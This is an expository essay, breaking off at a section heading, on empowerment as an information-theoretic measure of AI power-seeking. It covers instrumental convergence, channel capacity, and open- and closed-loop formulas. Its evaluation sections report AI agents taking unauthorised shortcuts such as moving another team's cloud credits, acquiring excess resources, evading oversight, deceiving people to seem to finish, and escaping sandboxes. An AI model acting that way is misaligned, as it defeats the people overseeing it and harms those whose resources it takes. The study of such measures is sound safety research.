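# Empowerment with and without feedback as a formal measure of power-seeking

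## Power-seeking and the idea of measuring influence in bits

Empowerment measures an agent's influence as the capacity, in bits, of the channel from its actions to the states that follow. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a utility function for any animal or robot, on the grounds that an agent with no particular task does well to keep its options open. Researchers in AI safety took it up because they want to recognise an AI system that is amassing power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, add that somebody should also track how much power people retain as AI agents spread through society. Both tasks require a quantitative measure, but it is harder to say whether a number computed from actions and their effects can show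 that an AI system seeks power, and not merely that it has some.

### Why anyone expects AI systems to seek power

The expectation rests mostly on the argument that, whatever an agent's final goals are, it will probably achieve them better if it stays in operation, holds more resources and knows more. An agent that plans competently will therefore tend to pursue these things. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made the idea prominent. It is called instrumental convergence because very different ends converge on the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups most of those means under the heading of power and sets out the further premises needed to predict catastrophe. These are that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, that developers will find it hard to be sure before release that they have trained out the tendency to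 seek power, and that a superhuman system that values power endangers people.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, because an agent has several goals at once and may refuse to sacrifice the rest. For example, money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The argument from instrumental convergence also requires that agents pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish that.

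Tarsney is more sympathetic. He proves that if one branch of a decision offers everything another branch offers and something more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take the larger one. But most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and he also proves that no ranking by power can settle all such choices without information about what the agent wants.

A measure might track any of three things that ordinary speech does not distinguish. An agent has power if it could bring about a wide range of outcomes from its current position. It gains power when it moves to a position from which it could bring about more. It seeks power when it chooses actions because they increase its power. An agent can gain power without seeking it, for example by inheriting a fortune. It can also seek power and fail to gain any, as when a clerk schemes for a promotion he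 never gets.

The literature does not always distinguish gaining power from seeking it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves theorems about what is optimal under most reward functions, counts an action as seeking power if it leads to states where the agent has more power. This is a definition of gaining power, since an agent that reaches those states by accident also satisfies it. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets much stricter conditions, hardly any of which concern the agent's surroundings. The agent has to make plans and act on them, and some of those plans have to involve taking power. It has to care about outcomes far enough in the future for the power to be useful. Taking power also has to look better to it overall than its best alternative, after it has weighed the chance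 of failure and its dislike of what it would have to do along the way.

Evaluators make a similar distinction in practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI agents used inside four large developers, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means and opportunity roughly correspond to having power, and motive to seeking it.

### A robot on nine cells

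Computing an agent's influence requires a model of the agent and its surroundings, usually a Markov decision process. For example, suppose a robot moves around a three-by-three grid of cells. The robot is the agent, which chooses actions. The environment is the floor, the walls and anything else that responds to those actions. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here is just the robot's cell. At each step the robot takes one of five actions: north, south, east, west or stay. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. The south-east corner holds an off switch, and once the robot reaches it, its actions have no further effect.

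The process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Usually there is also a reward R(s), the number of points for being in state s, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. If a flat battery would stop the robot, the state therefore has to include the battery's charge. Turner and colleagues begin with a version that has no rewards, which is enough for measuring influence because S, A and T determine what the robot can do.

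A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on what the agent has observed so far. "Go north until you reach the wall, then stay" is a policy, and so is picking one of the five actions at random every time. The policy is part of the agent, while the transition function T is part of the environment, so two robots in the same cell can have different policies and face the same T.

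The crudest way to score the robot's power is to count the cells it could occupy after one step, which works only when its actions are reliable. In that case the count is five from the centre, three from an ordinary corner and one from the off switch, which seems about right. If the floor is so icy that every action sends the robot in a random direction, it may still end up in several different cells from the centre, but it has no control over which one. A better score would measure how much the outcome depends on the robot's choice.

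### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, supplies such a number. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely cells has 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. The entropy of a variable that takes two values with probabilities p and 1 − p is usually written h(p). It peaks at 1 bit when p is one half, and h(0.1) is about 0.47 bits.

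Mutual information is how many bits knowing one random variable tells, on average, about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the four cases below, X is the position in which an agent sets a switch, and Y is the state of a lamp. The agent chooses "on" half the time, and in each case the lamp is then on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The cases differ in H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once the switch position is known.

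| Switch | H(Y \| X) | I(X; Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 0 | 1 bit |
| Lamp comes on at random | 1 | 0 bits |
| Does the opposite 10% of the time | h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 | ≈ 0.53 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 1 bit |

A switch that obeys nine times in ten scores only 0.53 bits because one that obeys five times in ten scores zero, and the first few errors lower the score the most. Even a 1% error rate takes off 0.08 bits. Reversing the wiring, as in the last row, doesn't lower the score, because an agent that knows about it can press the other way and get what it wants. Mutual information depends on whether the outcomes of different actions are distinguishable, not on whether they match the labels on the switch.

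So far the agent has used both positions equally. If it sets the 10% switch to "on" nine times in ten, the lamp is on 82% of the time, H(Y) falls to 0.68 bits and the mutual information to about 0.21. Nothing about the switch has changed, only the agent's habits. To get a property of the switch itself, one takes the largest value over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

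This is the channel capacity. Equal use happens to be optimal for all four switches, so the last column of the table gives their capacities.

Klyubin and colleagues stress two differences between capacity and mutual information. Capacity depends only on the channel, meaning the probabilities p(y | x) of each output given each input, while mutual information also depends on how the agent behaves. Mutual information is symmetric, since X and Y provide equal information about each other, whereas capacity has a causal direction because it presupposes that someone can set X at will. For example, if a man takes an umbrella whenever it rains, his actions carry a lot of information about the weather but have no influence on it.

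Shannon's theorem is about long runs. Someone who uses the 10% switch thousands of times, with a suitable code, can send nearly 0.53 bits per use with hardly any error. An agent that needs the lamp on once, tonight, cannot use such a code, so the switch's 90% chance of working is the more useful figure for that agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that any capacity has this long-run interpretation. They add that when actions have deterministic effects, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of histories that the agent can produce and an observer can tell apart.

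### Four tests for a measure of power-seeking

A measure of power-seeking should be zero when actions have no effect. This *null test* guards against mistaking knowledge or correlation for influence. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with a hundred different actions that all produce the same perceived result, and conclude that it has no control over the world. The robot on its off switch is the same case with five actions. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent can have complete knowledge and no empowerment, using an agent that observes an n-bit secret at the outset but has only actions that do nothing. A score based on mutual information in logs of behaviour can fail the null test, as the example of the man with the umbrella shows. A capacity passes, provided that the channel describes what the actions cause and not just what accompanies them.

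The *feedback test* checks whether a measure counts reactive skill. Suppose that before each press a coin toss decides whether the switch works normally or in reverse, and an indicator light shows which. An agent that chooses its action before seeing the light has 0 bits of influence over the lamp, the same as with the random switch. If it looks at the light first, it can turn the lamp on or off as it likes, which gives it 1 bit.

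Much of what capable AI agents do depends on feedback. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put language models in charge of a Linux machine, allowed them up to 25 turns per task and gave them test results as they worked. A list of commands written before the first turn would capture little of what a model can do there. The instrumental convergence argument also depends on feedback. Tarsney points out that free information can only widen the range of outcomes open to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But information widens that range only if later actions can depend on it, so acquiring information, one of the standard convergent goals, is no use to an agent whose actions are fixed. The 2005 definition of empowerment has this limitation because it treats actions as independent of the system's state. Klyubin and colleagues mention in a footnote that knowing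 the state of a channel may raise its capacity, but they leave the more general treatment aside.

The *relevance test* requires a measure to distinguish useful control from useless control. *Prediction and Empowerment* describes an agent that never observes the quantity of interest but can set m binary digits of an unrelated distractor, which gives it m bits of empowerment over the distractor. Similarly, control of twenty indicator lamps in a locked cupboard counts as 20 bits, while control of the bolt on a building's only door counts as 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment. The assistant can prefer an interface that gives her broad influence over things irrelevant to all her possible goals to one that would let her attain every goal.

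The relevance test conflicts with what Klyubin and colleagues saw as the main advantage of their approach, that the number does not depend on the task or on what the actions and states mean. Tarsney has a reason to want the same independence, because a notion of power cannot vary with an agent's goals if it is meant to predict behaviour when those goals are unknown. It seems that a measure can pass the relevance test only by bringing in some family of possible goals, which somebody has to choose. Another risk of bringing in goals is that power becomes useful by definition, which makes its usefulness uninteresting. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, raises this objection to using "power" to mean just the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost.

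The *motive test*, which requires telling seeking power from having it, is the hardest. Capacity is a property of the channel, so two robots in the centre cell get the same score even if one is heading for the off switch and the other away from it. The behaviour that attains the maximum does not help identify motive either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it a device for scoring the state and say explicitly that it does not model what the person will do.

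Observing what agents do provides some evidence of power-seeking, but it is limited. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, they estimated rates from 0 to about 5% per model, after correcting for the bias of their automated judges. Taking more than the task needs is good evidence that an agent gained power but weaker evidence that it sought power, because the judges flagged the excess whether or not the model's written reasoning showed an intent to gain power. Excess can also come from carelessness, as when an administrator grants more permissions than necessary.

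In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) get closer to measuring motive by varying the incentive. Each of their seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team's budget. In two of the eight conditions, the instructions permit the shortcut, and these two differ only in whether it helps with the task. A model that takes the shortcut only when it helps is presumably responding to its usefulness. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, they counted 86 cases of shortcut behaviour (5.1%), about two thirds of them from two Gemini models. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, the largest effect of any condition.

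Being useful for the task at hand is still different from being useful for gaining power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on evidence gathered mainly in February and March of that year, concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to seem to finish. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to complete a job may end up with as much influence as one that breaks out to gain influence, and a score based on the state they both end up in will be the same. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the first agent would have stayed inside if it had had an easier way to finish the job.

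## Empowerment without feedback

The measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 concerns an agent that chooses its next n actions all at once and then carries them out whatever happens. Its open-loop empowerment in a starting state s₀ is

E(s₀) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s₀), over all distributions p(a₁…aₙ)

A₁…Aₙ is the sequence of actions, Sₙ is the state after the last action, and n is the horizon. "Open-loop" is an engineering term for control without feedback, as in a toaster that runs for two minutes without checking the colour of the bread. The agent cannot change its choice in response to what it observes along the way, so the formula treats each sequence as a single large action. The robot on nine cells has five actions, so it has 25 large actions at a horizon of two. Intermediate states matter only through their effect on the final state.

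The 2005 formula does not include s₀, although the experiments in the same paper have a separate value for each starting cell. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) made the dependence on the starting state explicit.

### What the formula assumes

The formula for empowerment, like that for any channel capacity, assumes that someone can set the input at will. The 2008 paper describes this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A random source independent of the rest of the system then chooses the actions, so any correlation between that source and the final state must have passed through the actions.

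The relevant quantity is therefore the probability of an outcome when somebody intervenes to set the action, which can differ from its probability when the agent chose that action. According to Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013), recorded behaviour can stand in for intervention only if nothing causes both the action and the outcome, and the outcome does not influence the action. Records of the man with the umbrella fail this condition because the weather influences whether he carries one.

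The distribution that attains the maximum is used only to measure the agent's influence, and the agent never has to act on it. Giving every sequence the same probability would be simpler, but Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show that this can badly understate the agent's influence. In their example, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no influence. The maximum is 1 bit, which is right for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

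Because the formula ignores the agent's actual policy, its result is a property of a state and a set of available actions. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, accordingly treat empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent's body and its environment, and note that any real controller may achieve less. For an AI system, open-loop empowerment measures the access it has been given rather than its skill. A strong language model and a weak one that can issue the same commands on the same machine therefore have the same open-loop empowerment, although only the strong one may know which commands would do anything interesting.

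### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world each sequence leads to exactly one final state, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty remains and H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ) is zero. The mutual information then equals H(Sₙ), the entropy of the final state. Entropy is largest when all the possibilities are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing evenly among those. Therefore

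E(s₀) = log₂ (number of distinguishable states reachable in exactly n steps)

For the robot on the three-by-three grid, this gives the following values in bits.

| Starting cell | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corner | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 |
| Middle of a side | log₂ 4 = 2 | log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 |
| Centre | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 |
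| Off switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 25 two-step sequences from the centre end in only nine cells, because different sequences can lead to the same cell, as north-then-east and east-then-north do. The formula counts destinations, not routes. Klyubin and colleagues found that on an infinite grid without walls, the number of destinations after n steps is 2n² + 2n + 1. For five steps, the 3,125 possible sequences lead to 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

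Empowerment depends on which outcomes the robot can distinguish as well as which it can reach. If the robot could sense only which row it was in, the centre's empowerment would be log₂ 3 for both one step and two, even though the robot could still reach all the same cells.

### Doors that sometimes fail

When actions have noisy outcomes, calculating empowerment takes more than counting the reachable states. Suppose a corridor has N doors leading to N different rooms, and the agent pushes one of them. With probability p the door opens. Otherwise, a guard takes the agent to a cell, which is the same whichever door it tried.

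If the agent picks every door equally often, it ends up in the cell with probability 1 − p and in each room with probability p/N. The uncertainty about where it ends up has two parts. There is the question of whether the door opened, worth h(p) bits, and in a fraction p of cases there is the further question of which room it opened onto, worth log₂ N bits:

H(S) = h(p) + p·log₂ N

Somebody who knows which door the agent tried is uncertain only about whether it opened, so H(S | A) = h(p). Subtracting leaves

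I(A; S) = p·log₂ N

Choosing some doors more often than others would reduce the p·log₂ N term without changing either h(p) term, so equal probabilities are optimal and the capacity is p·log₂ N. Information theorists call this set-up an erasure channel, because failure erases all trace of the input. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) derives the same capacity as (1 − ε)·log q, where q is the number of inputs and ε is the probability of failure.

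With eight doors, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment if they always open, 2.7 if they open nine times in ten, and 1.5 if they open half the time. Unreliability reduces empowerment much less here than with the lamp switch, which gave only 0.53 bits when it worked nine times in ten. Two doors with the same reliability give 0.9 bits. The difference arises because a switch failure produces exactly what the other setting would normally have produced, while a door failure leaves the agent in the cell, which is distinct from all the rooms.

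The formula also trades reliability against variety at a fixed rate. Sixty-four doors that open half the time are worth 3 bits, the same as eight doors that always open. But an agent that needs to get into one particular room is better off with the eight, if both sets include a door to that room. Over one step, the score also doesn't depend on how bad failure is, so it would be the same whether failure left the agent in a comfortable waiting room or destroyed it.

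### Computing the capacity

Most noisy channels have no such formula. Researchers usually compute their capacity with the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm, which starts from an arbitrary probe and improves it. Arimoto and Blahut found the algorithm independently about fifty years ago (Fasoulakis 2024, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*).

1. List every action sequence a and, using a model of the environment, work out the probability p(s | a) of each final state s.
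2. Give every sequence the same probability p(a).
3. Average over the sequences to get the overall probability p(s) of each final state.
4. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes depart from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)].
5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the estimate of the capacity, Σ p(a) d(a), no longer changes appreciably.

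d(a) is large when a sequence leads to outcomes that the other sequences rarely produce, so each pass shifts probability towards sequences with distinctive effects. In the example with 100 actions, each action starts with a probability of 0.01, which gives the common outcome an overall probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. Step 5 therefore multiplies the probability of the unusual action by 100 and that of the others by barely more than 1. After rescaling, the unusual action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest, so a single pass is enough to reach the full 1 bit.

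A single pass is enough in a deterministic world if the starting distribution gives every sequence a nonzero probability. Noisy channels take more passes, but convergence doesn't account for most of the computation. Fasoulakis puts the total number of operations at roughly the number of inputs times the number of outputs, multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly.

Empowerment without feedback is hard to compute exactly because there are so many inputs. With |A| actions and a horizon of n, there are |A|ⁿ action sequences, so each further step multiplies the work by |A|. The robot with five actions has 3,125 sequences at five steps, 9.8 million at ten and about 95 trillion at twenty. A language model with only 100 possible commands and 25 turns would have 10⁵⁰. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the exact method also has to solve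 a separate problem for every starting state, since the solution for one state doesn't help solve neighbouring ones.

In a deterministic world, one can compute empowerment by listing the states reachable in one step, then the states reachable from those, and so on, without listing the action sequences. This doesn't work in a noisy world, because two sequences can reach the same states with different probabilities. Salge and colleagues describe an approximation by Anthony and co-workers that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends those from their endpoints, and repeats. This makes longer horizons feasible but doesn't guarantee finding the best long sequences.

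### Boxes, mazes and a balancing pole

The first experiments showed which kinds of state have high empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite grid with a single box and computed its five-step empowerment from each cell. An immovable box got in the agent's way, so empowerment fell from 5.93 bits far from the box to as little as 5.86 close to it. If the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits nearby. That corresponds to about 220 combinations of agent and box positions, compared with 61 positions for the agent alone. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits in every cell.

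The agent was given no information about boxes, and the formula was the same throughout. A movable object counts as an opportunity and an immovable one as an obstacle only because of how they alter the channel. This appealed to people looking for a general theory of motivation. It might also interest someone worried about AI systems that accumulate resources, since a resource is roughly something that gives its holder more distinguishable futures.

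In the second experiment the agent moved around a maze of ten by ten cells. At a horizon of ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits to 6.41 bits, and from the cell with the highest value the agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is a little surprising, because ten-step empowerment depends only on what lies within ten steps, while average distance depends on the whole maze. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody knew how generally this connection held, and it clearly can fail if the world is very different beyond the horizon. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, have since proved that highly empowered states lie at the centre of what an agent can reach, in a precise geometrical sense. Their proof is for a version of empowerment in which the agent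 reacts to what it observes, so it does not directly settle whether the connection holds for the 2005 measure.

The 2008 paper then examined behaviour, using a cart that runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, so ten pushes give 1,024 possible sequences. The agent senses only the angle of the pole, which the researchers sorted into 101 bins. They ran each sequence from 625 slightly different starting positions, which added a little noise to the outcomes.

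If the pole leans too far, empowerment drops abruptly to zero, because the pole will fall whatever the agent does. The agent tries each of the two pushes in its model, calculates the ten-step empowerment of the state that would follow, and makes the push that leads to the higher value. It repeats this from each new state. This rule balances the pole, though nobody gave the agent that goal and it plans no more than eleven steps ahead.

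Empowerment was highest when the pole leaned to one side while swinging back up, at 0.07 bits more than when it was upright, but the agent could not get the pole into that state with its own pushes. An agent that climbs a measure of influence may therefore not reach its maximum. The result also seems to depend partly on the researchers' choice to count only the pole's angle.

With a horizon of one step, the same rule would take the robot on nine cells to the centre and keep it there. With a horizon of four, every cell except the off switch has the same score, so the rule doesn't favour any of them over the others. At any horizon, an agent that moves toward higher open-loop empowerment avoids the switch, even if it has no other goal.

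When states and actions are continuous, the controller can follow the gradient of empowerment instead of comparing a few options. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The controller approximates the effect of small actions by a linear function, computes the capacity of the resulting channel, and finds the direction in which changing the state would increase that capacity fastest. It then applies the action that moves the state in that direction, and repeats.

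They object that the probe is unrelated to the real action, because it covers small departures from doing nothing while a separate rule determines what the robot does. Their alternative centres the probe on the robot's planned sequence of actions and adjusts that sequence to raise the capacity, so one distribution is used for both probing and acting. It also avoids the second derivatives that the standard controller needs.

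### Horizon

If the horizon is too short, empowerment misses influence that takes longer to appear. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. The environment shows nothing until after the second choice, when it reveals only whether the two choices differed. One-step empowerment at the start is 0 bits, since the first choice has no visible effect, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues note that one-step empowerment is also the same in the middle of an open field as in a small room whose walls are just over one step away. A longer horizon, such as ten steps, may distinguish the two.

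A longer horizon can lower empowerment. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, one of them a dead end, and two actions. From the first state, empowerment is 0.77 bits at one step, rises to 1.12 at two and then declines, reaching 1.01 at five. It declines because only influence on the final state counts, and influence visible after two steps can fade by the fifth.

The same example shows how much the result depends on the choice of probe. From the second state, the agent can always reach either of two distinct outcomes, which gives it 1 bit at every horizon. But most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the dead end, so an agent that picked among them at random would have only 0.19 bits.

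At the other extreme, a very long horizon can give every state the same score. An agent with 100 steps can reach all 100 cells of the ten-by-ten maze from anywhere in it, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The nine-cell robot's scores become equal at four steps. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings that can do anything from anywhere have no reason to prefer one place to another. This limits the measure's use for detecting an AI system that is gaining power, because the score stops rising once the system can reach everything the measure counts, even if it becomes able to get there in a tenth of the time.

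### Sensors

The box experiment showed that the score depends on what the agent can perceive as well as on what it can do. This is deliberate, because Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that an animal could in principle work out for itself. It is less suited to assessing an AI system, because an agent that pushes around a box it cannot perceive still changes the room, and any people there will notice the change.

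Takahashi and Hayashi distinguish observation empowerment, where the channel ends at the agent's sensors, from state empowerment, where it ends at the full state of the environment. Only state empowerment would register side effects that the agent doesn't perceive, but computing it requires access to the full state, which is mostly available in simulators.

One can also narrow the output on purpose. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix selects which parts of the future state count. This is one way to pass the relevance test, for example by including the door bolt and leaving out the lamps in the cupboard, but someone has to choose which parts to include.

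Adding sensors can also make empowerment a worse measure of power. If the agent's sensor reading included a record of every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different reading. Empowerment would then be the same in every state, even one where a robot is sitting on its off switch, because it would always equal the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences.

### Resolution

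In a continuous world without noise, empowerment can be infinite. Suppose an agent can move a pointer to any position between 0 and 1 and then read the position exactly. If the reading had one decimal place, the agent could distinguish about ten outcomes, which gives it about 3.3 bits of empowerment. Each further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits, and a real number has infinitely many decimal places. The infinity comes from assuming perfect precision, not from the pointer being especially powerful.

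Computer simulations have finite precision, but that does not rescue the measure. Jung and colleagues note that in a deterministic simulation of a continuous system nearly every sequence ends in a slightly different state, so that empowerment takes its maximum value everywhere. Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the outcome, so that two outcomes count as different only if they are far enough apart. If the noise follows a normal distribution with variance V, and the agent's effect on one quantity has a variance of at most P, the capacity is

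C = ½ log₂ (1 + P/V)

The limit P is needed as well, because an agent that could push arbitrarily hard could drown out any noise. With P/V at 100, the capacity is 3.3 bits, and cutting V to a quarter of its value adds almost exactly 1 bit.

If the agent controls the same number of independent quantities in every state, changing V shifts all the scores by roughly the same amount and leaves the ranking of states roughly unchanged. Otherwise, the ranking can change. Suppose that the agent controls one quantity with a P/V of 10,000 in one state, and two quantities with a P/V of 50 each in another. The first state scores 6.6 bits and the second 5.7. If the noise variance falls to a sixteenth, the scores become 8.6 and 9.6, so the second state ranks higher. A smaller V, which means finer resolution, favours control over many quantities relative to strong control over a few.

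Dividing a continuum into bins can make measured empowerment depend on where the bin boundaries fall. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 to the left or right along a line and reads its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, both moves leave the reading unchanged. At 1.5, one move gives a reading of 1 and the other a reading of 2, so the agent appears to have gained one bit of empowerment, although the line is uniform. The gain is real if the sensor works that way. If the researcher introduced the rounding for convenience, the gain is an artefact, and an agent trained to maximise empowerment would still move to 1.5.

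Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report the horizon and resolution with the result, and to use the same resolution when they compare systems. Without these settings, a figure such as "6 bits of empowerment" has no definite meaning.

### What the agent knows at the start

The definition assumes that the agent cannot react during the sequence, but it can account for what the agent knows beforehand. Salge and colleagues distinguish three cases: the agent may know its exact starting state, only a coarser context such as being in the northern half of the maze, or nothing about where it starts. More knowledge never lowers average empowerment, because the agent can use it to choose a distribution over action sequences that suits its situation.

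The lamp switch whose wiring depends on a coin toss shows the limit of conditioning on s₀. If the toss comes before the start and s₀ includes its result, the agent has the full 1 bit. If the toss comes one step later, after the agent has committed to an action sequence, the formula gives 0 bits even though the indicator light shows the result.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed that in most scenarios feedback would make little difference to empowerment values and would greatly increase the computation needed. They also mention that in 2010 Capdepuy used a quantity called directed information to work out an example in which feedback does increase empowerment.

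## Directed information: counting influence when the agent can react

The 2005 formula does not correctly measure the influence of an agent whose actions depend on what it observes, because mutual information then also counts the world's influence on the agent. Suppose a robot has a button that isn't connected to anything, next to a lamp that is randomly on or off each second. The robot presses the button whenever the lamp was on a second earlier. Over ten seconds, nine of its ten actions copy a random observation, so the mutual information between its actions and its observations is 9 bits, although it has no control over the lamp.

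Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013) give the general result in *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*. If each input copies the previous output, the mutual information is the entropy of all the outputs except the last. Maximising it over reactive policies would therefore favour policies that copy the outputs. The measure would fail the null test, because even a robot on its off switch could get a high score if its sensor was noisy enough.

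In *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, Tatikonda and Mitter trace the problem to later actions. An action that responds to an observation carries information about it, and mutual information counts that information as the agent's influence, as if the action had produced the observation. They quote the engineer James Massey's remark that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity."

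### Massey's definition

In 1990 Massey proposed counting, for each observation, only the actions that came before it. He credited the idea to Hans Marko, who had published a theory of two-way communication in 1973. If the agent acts and then observes at each step, the directed information from its actions to its observations is

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

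The i-th term is the average amount by which knowing the actions up to step i reduces uncertainty about observation i, given the earlier observations. Mutual information splits into a similar sum, except that every term uses all n actions, including those after observation i. For the robot with the dead button, every term of the directed information is zero because its actions so far don't help predict the lamp.

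Massey and P. C. Massey proved in 2005 that the two quantities differ by exactly the influence in the other direction. For two steps, this conservation law is

I(A₁A₂; O₁O₂) = I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁A₂; O₂ | O₁) + I(O₁; A₂ | A₁)

The first two terms on the right are the directed information from actions to observations. The last term is the influence of the first observation on the second action. Without feedback, the agent's actions don't depend on what it observes, so the last term is zero and directed information equals mutual information.

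The formula requires the correct order of events. Derpich and colleagues point out that if observation i actually comes before action i, and the agent copies it at once, the formula attributes all of the observations' entropy to the agent. If a log gave each observation the same step number as the action it prompted, the formula would therefore attribute the rain to the man with the umbrella. They fix this by counting only actions that came early enough to affect the observation.

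Hidden causes remain a problem when we calculate directed information from recorded behaviour. If the man listens to a weather forecast that the record leaves out, his umbrella helps to predict rain even given all the past weather, and this is counted as influence. A capacity avoids this problem because it is a maximum over only those policies that choose actions using the agent's own record and independent randomness.

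### Capdepuy's closed-loop empowerment

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, applied directed information to empowerment. His closed-loop empowerment in a starting state s₀ is

E(s₀) = max I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ | s₀), over all policies

Each action may now depend on all earlier actions and observations. Capdepuy says that Klyubin, without knowing Massey's work, had found an equivalent quantity by introducing an outside variable as the source of the information the agent puts into the world.

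Capdepuy also defines a version for the final state alone. It adds up how much information each action provides about the final state, given the agent's earlier actions and observations.

He distinguishes feedback, which arrives while the agent is acting, from context, which the agent has before it starts. His numerical examples of the value of information in the same chapter concern context. In one, a logic gate behaves like the lamp switch whose wiring depends on a coin toss, so the agent has 0 bits of influence without the context and 1 bit with it. In the other, an agent is equally likely to be at either end of a line of three cells and can move left, move right or stay. Its one-step empowerment is 0.58 bits if it doesn't know which end it is at and 1 bit if it does.

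Either example becomes an example of feedback if the agent must take an idle first step before it finds out. An agent that fixes both actions in advance then gets the lower value for the final outcome, while an agent that can react gets the higher one.

Feedback can never reduce the maximum, since a reactive agent can ignore what it observes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this to show that closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory is at least as large as the open-loop and final-state forms, because the maximum also covers fixed action sequences and the trajectory includes the final state. They also give an upper limit of n·log₂|A| bits, so feedback cannot give an agent more influence than its choice of actions could carry.

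One can also define the same capacity by treating a complete rule for reacting as a single input. Shannon called such rules strategies, and Tatikonda and Mitter call them code-functions. The agent picks a rule before it starts and never changes it, so the problem becomes one without feedback. But with two actions, two possible observations and five steps, there are more than two billion rules, compared with 32 action sequences. Tatikonda and Mitter prove that one can maximise directed information instead, which in this case means choosing 341 probabilities, one for each history of actions and observations that the agent might have when it acts. For channels whose state evolves step by step, they show how to do this by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it.

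### When feedback raises capacity

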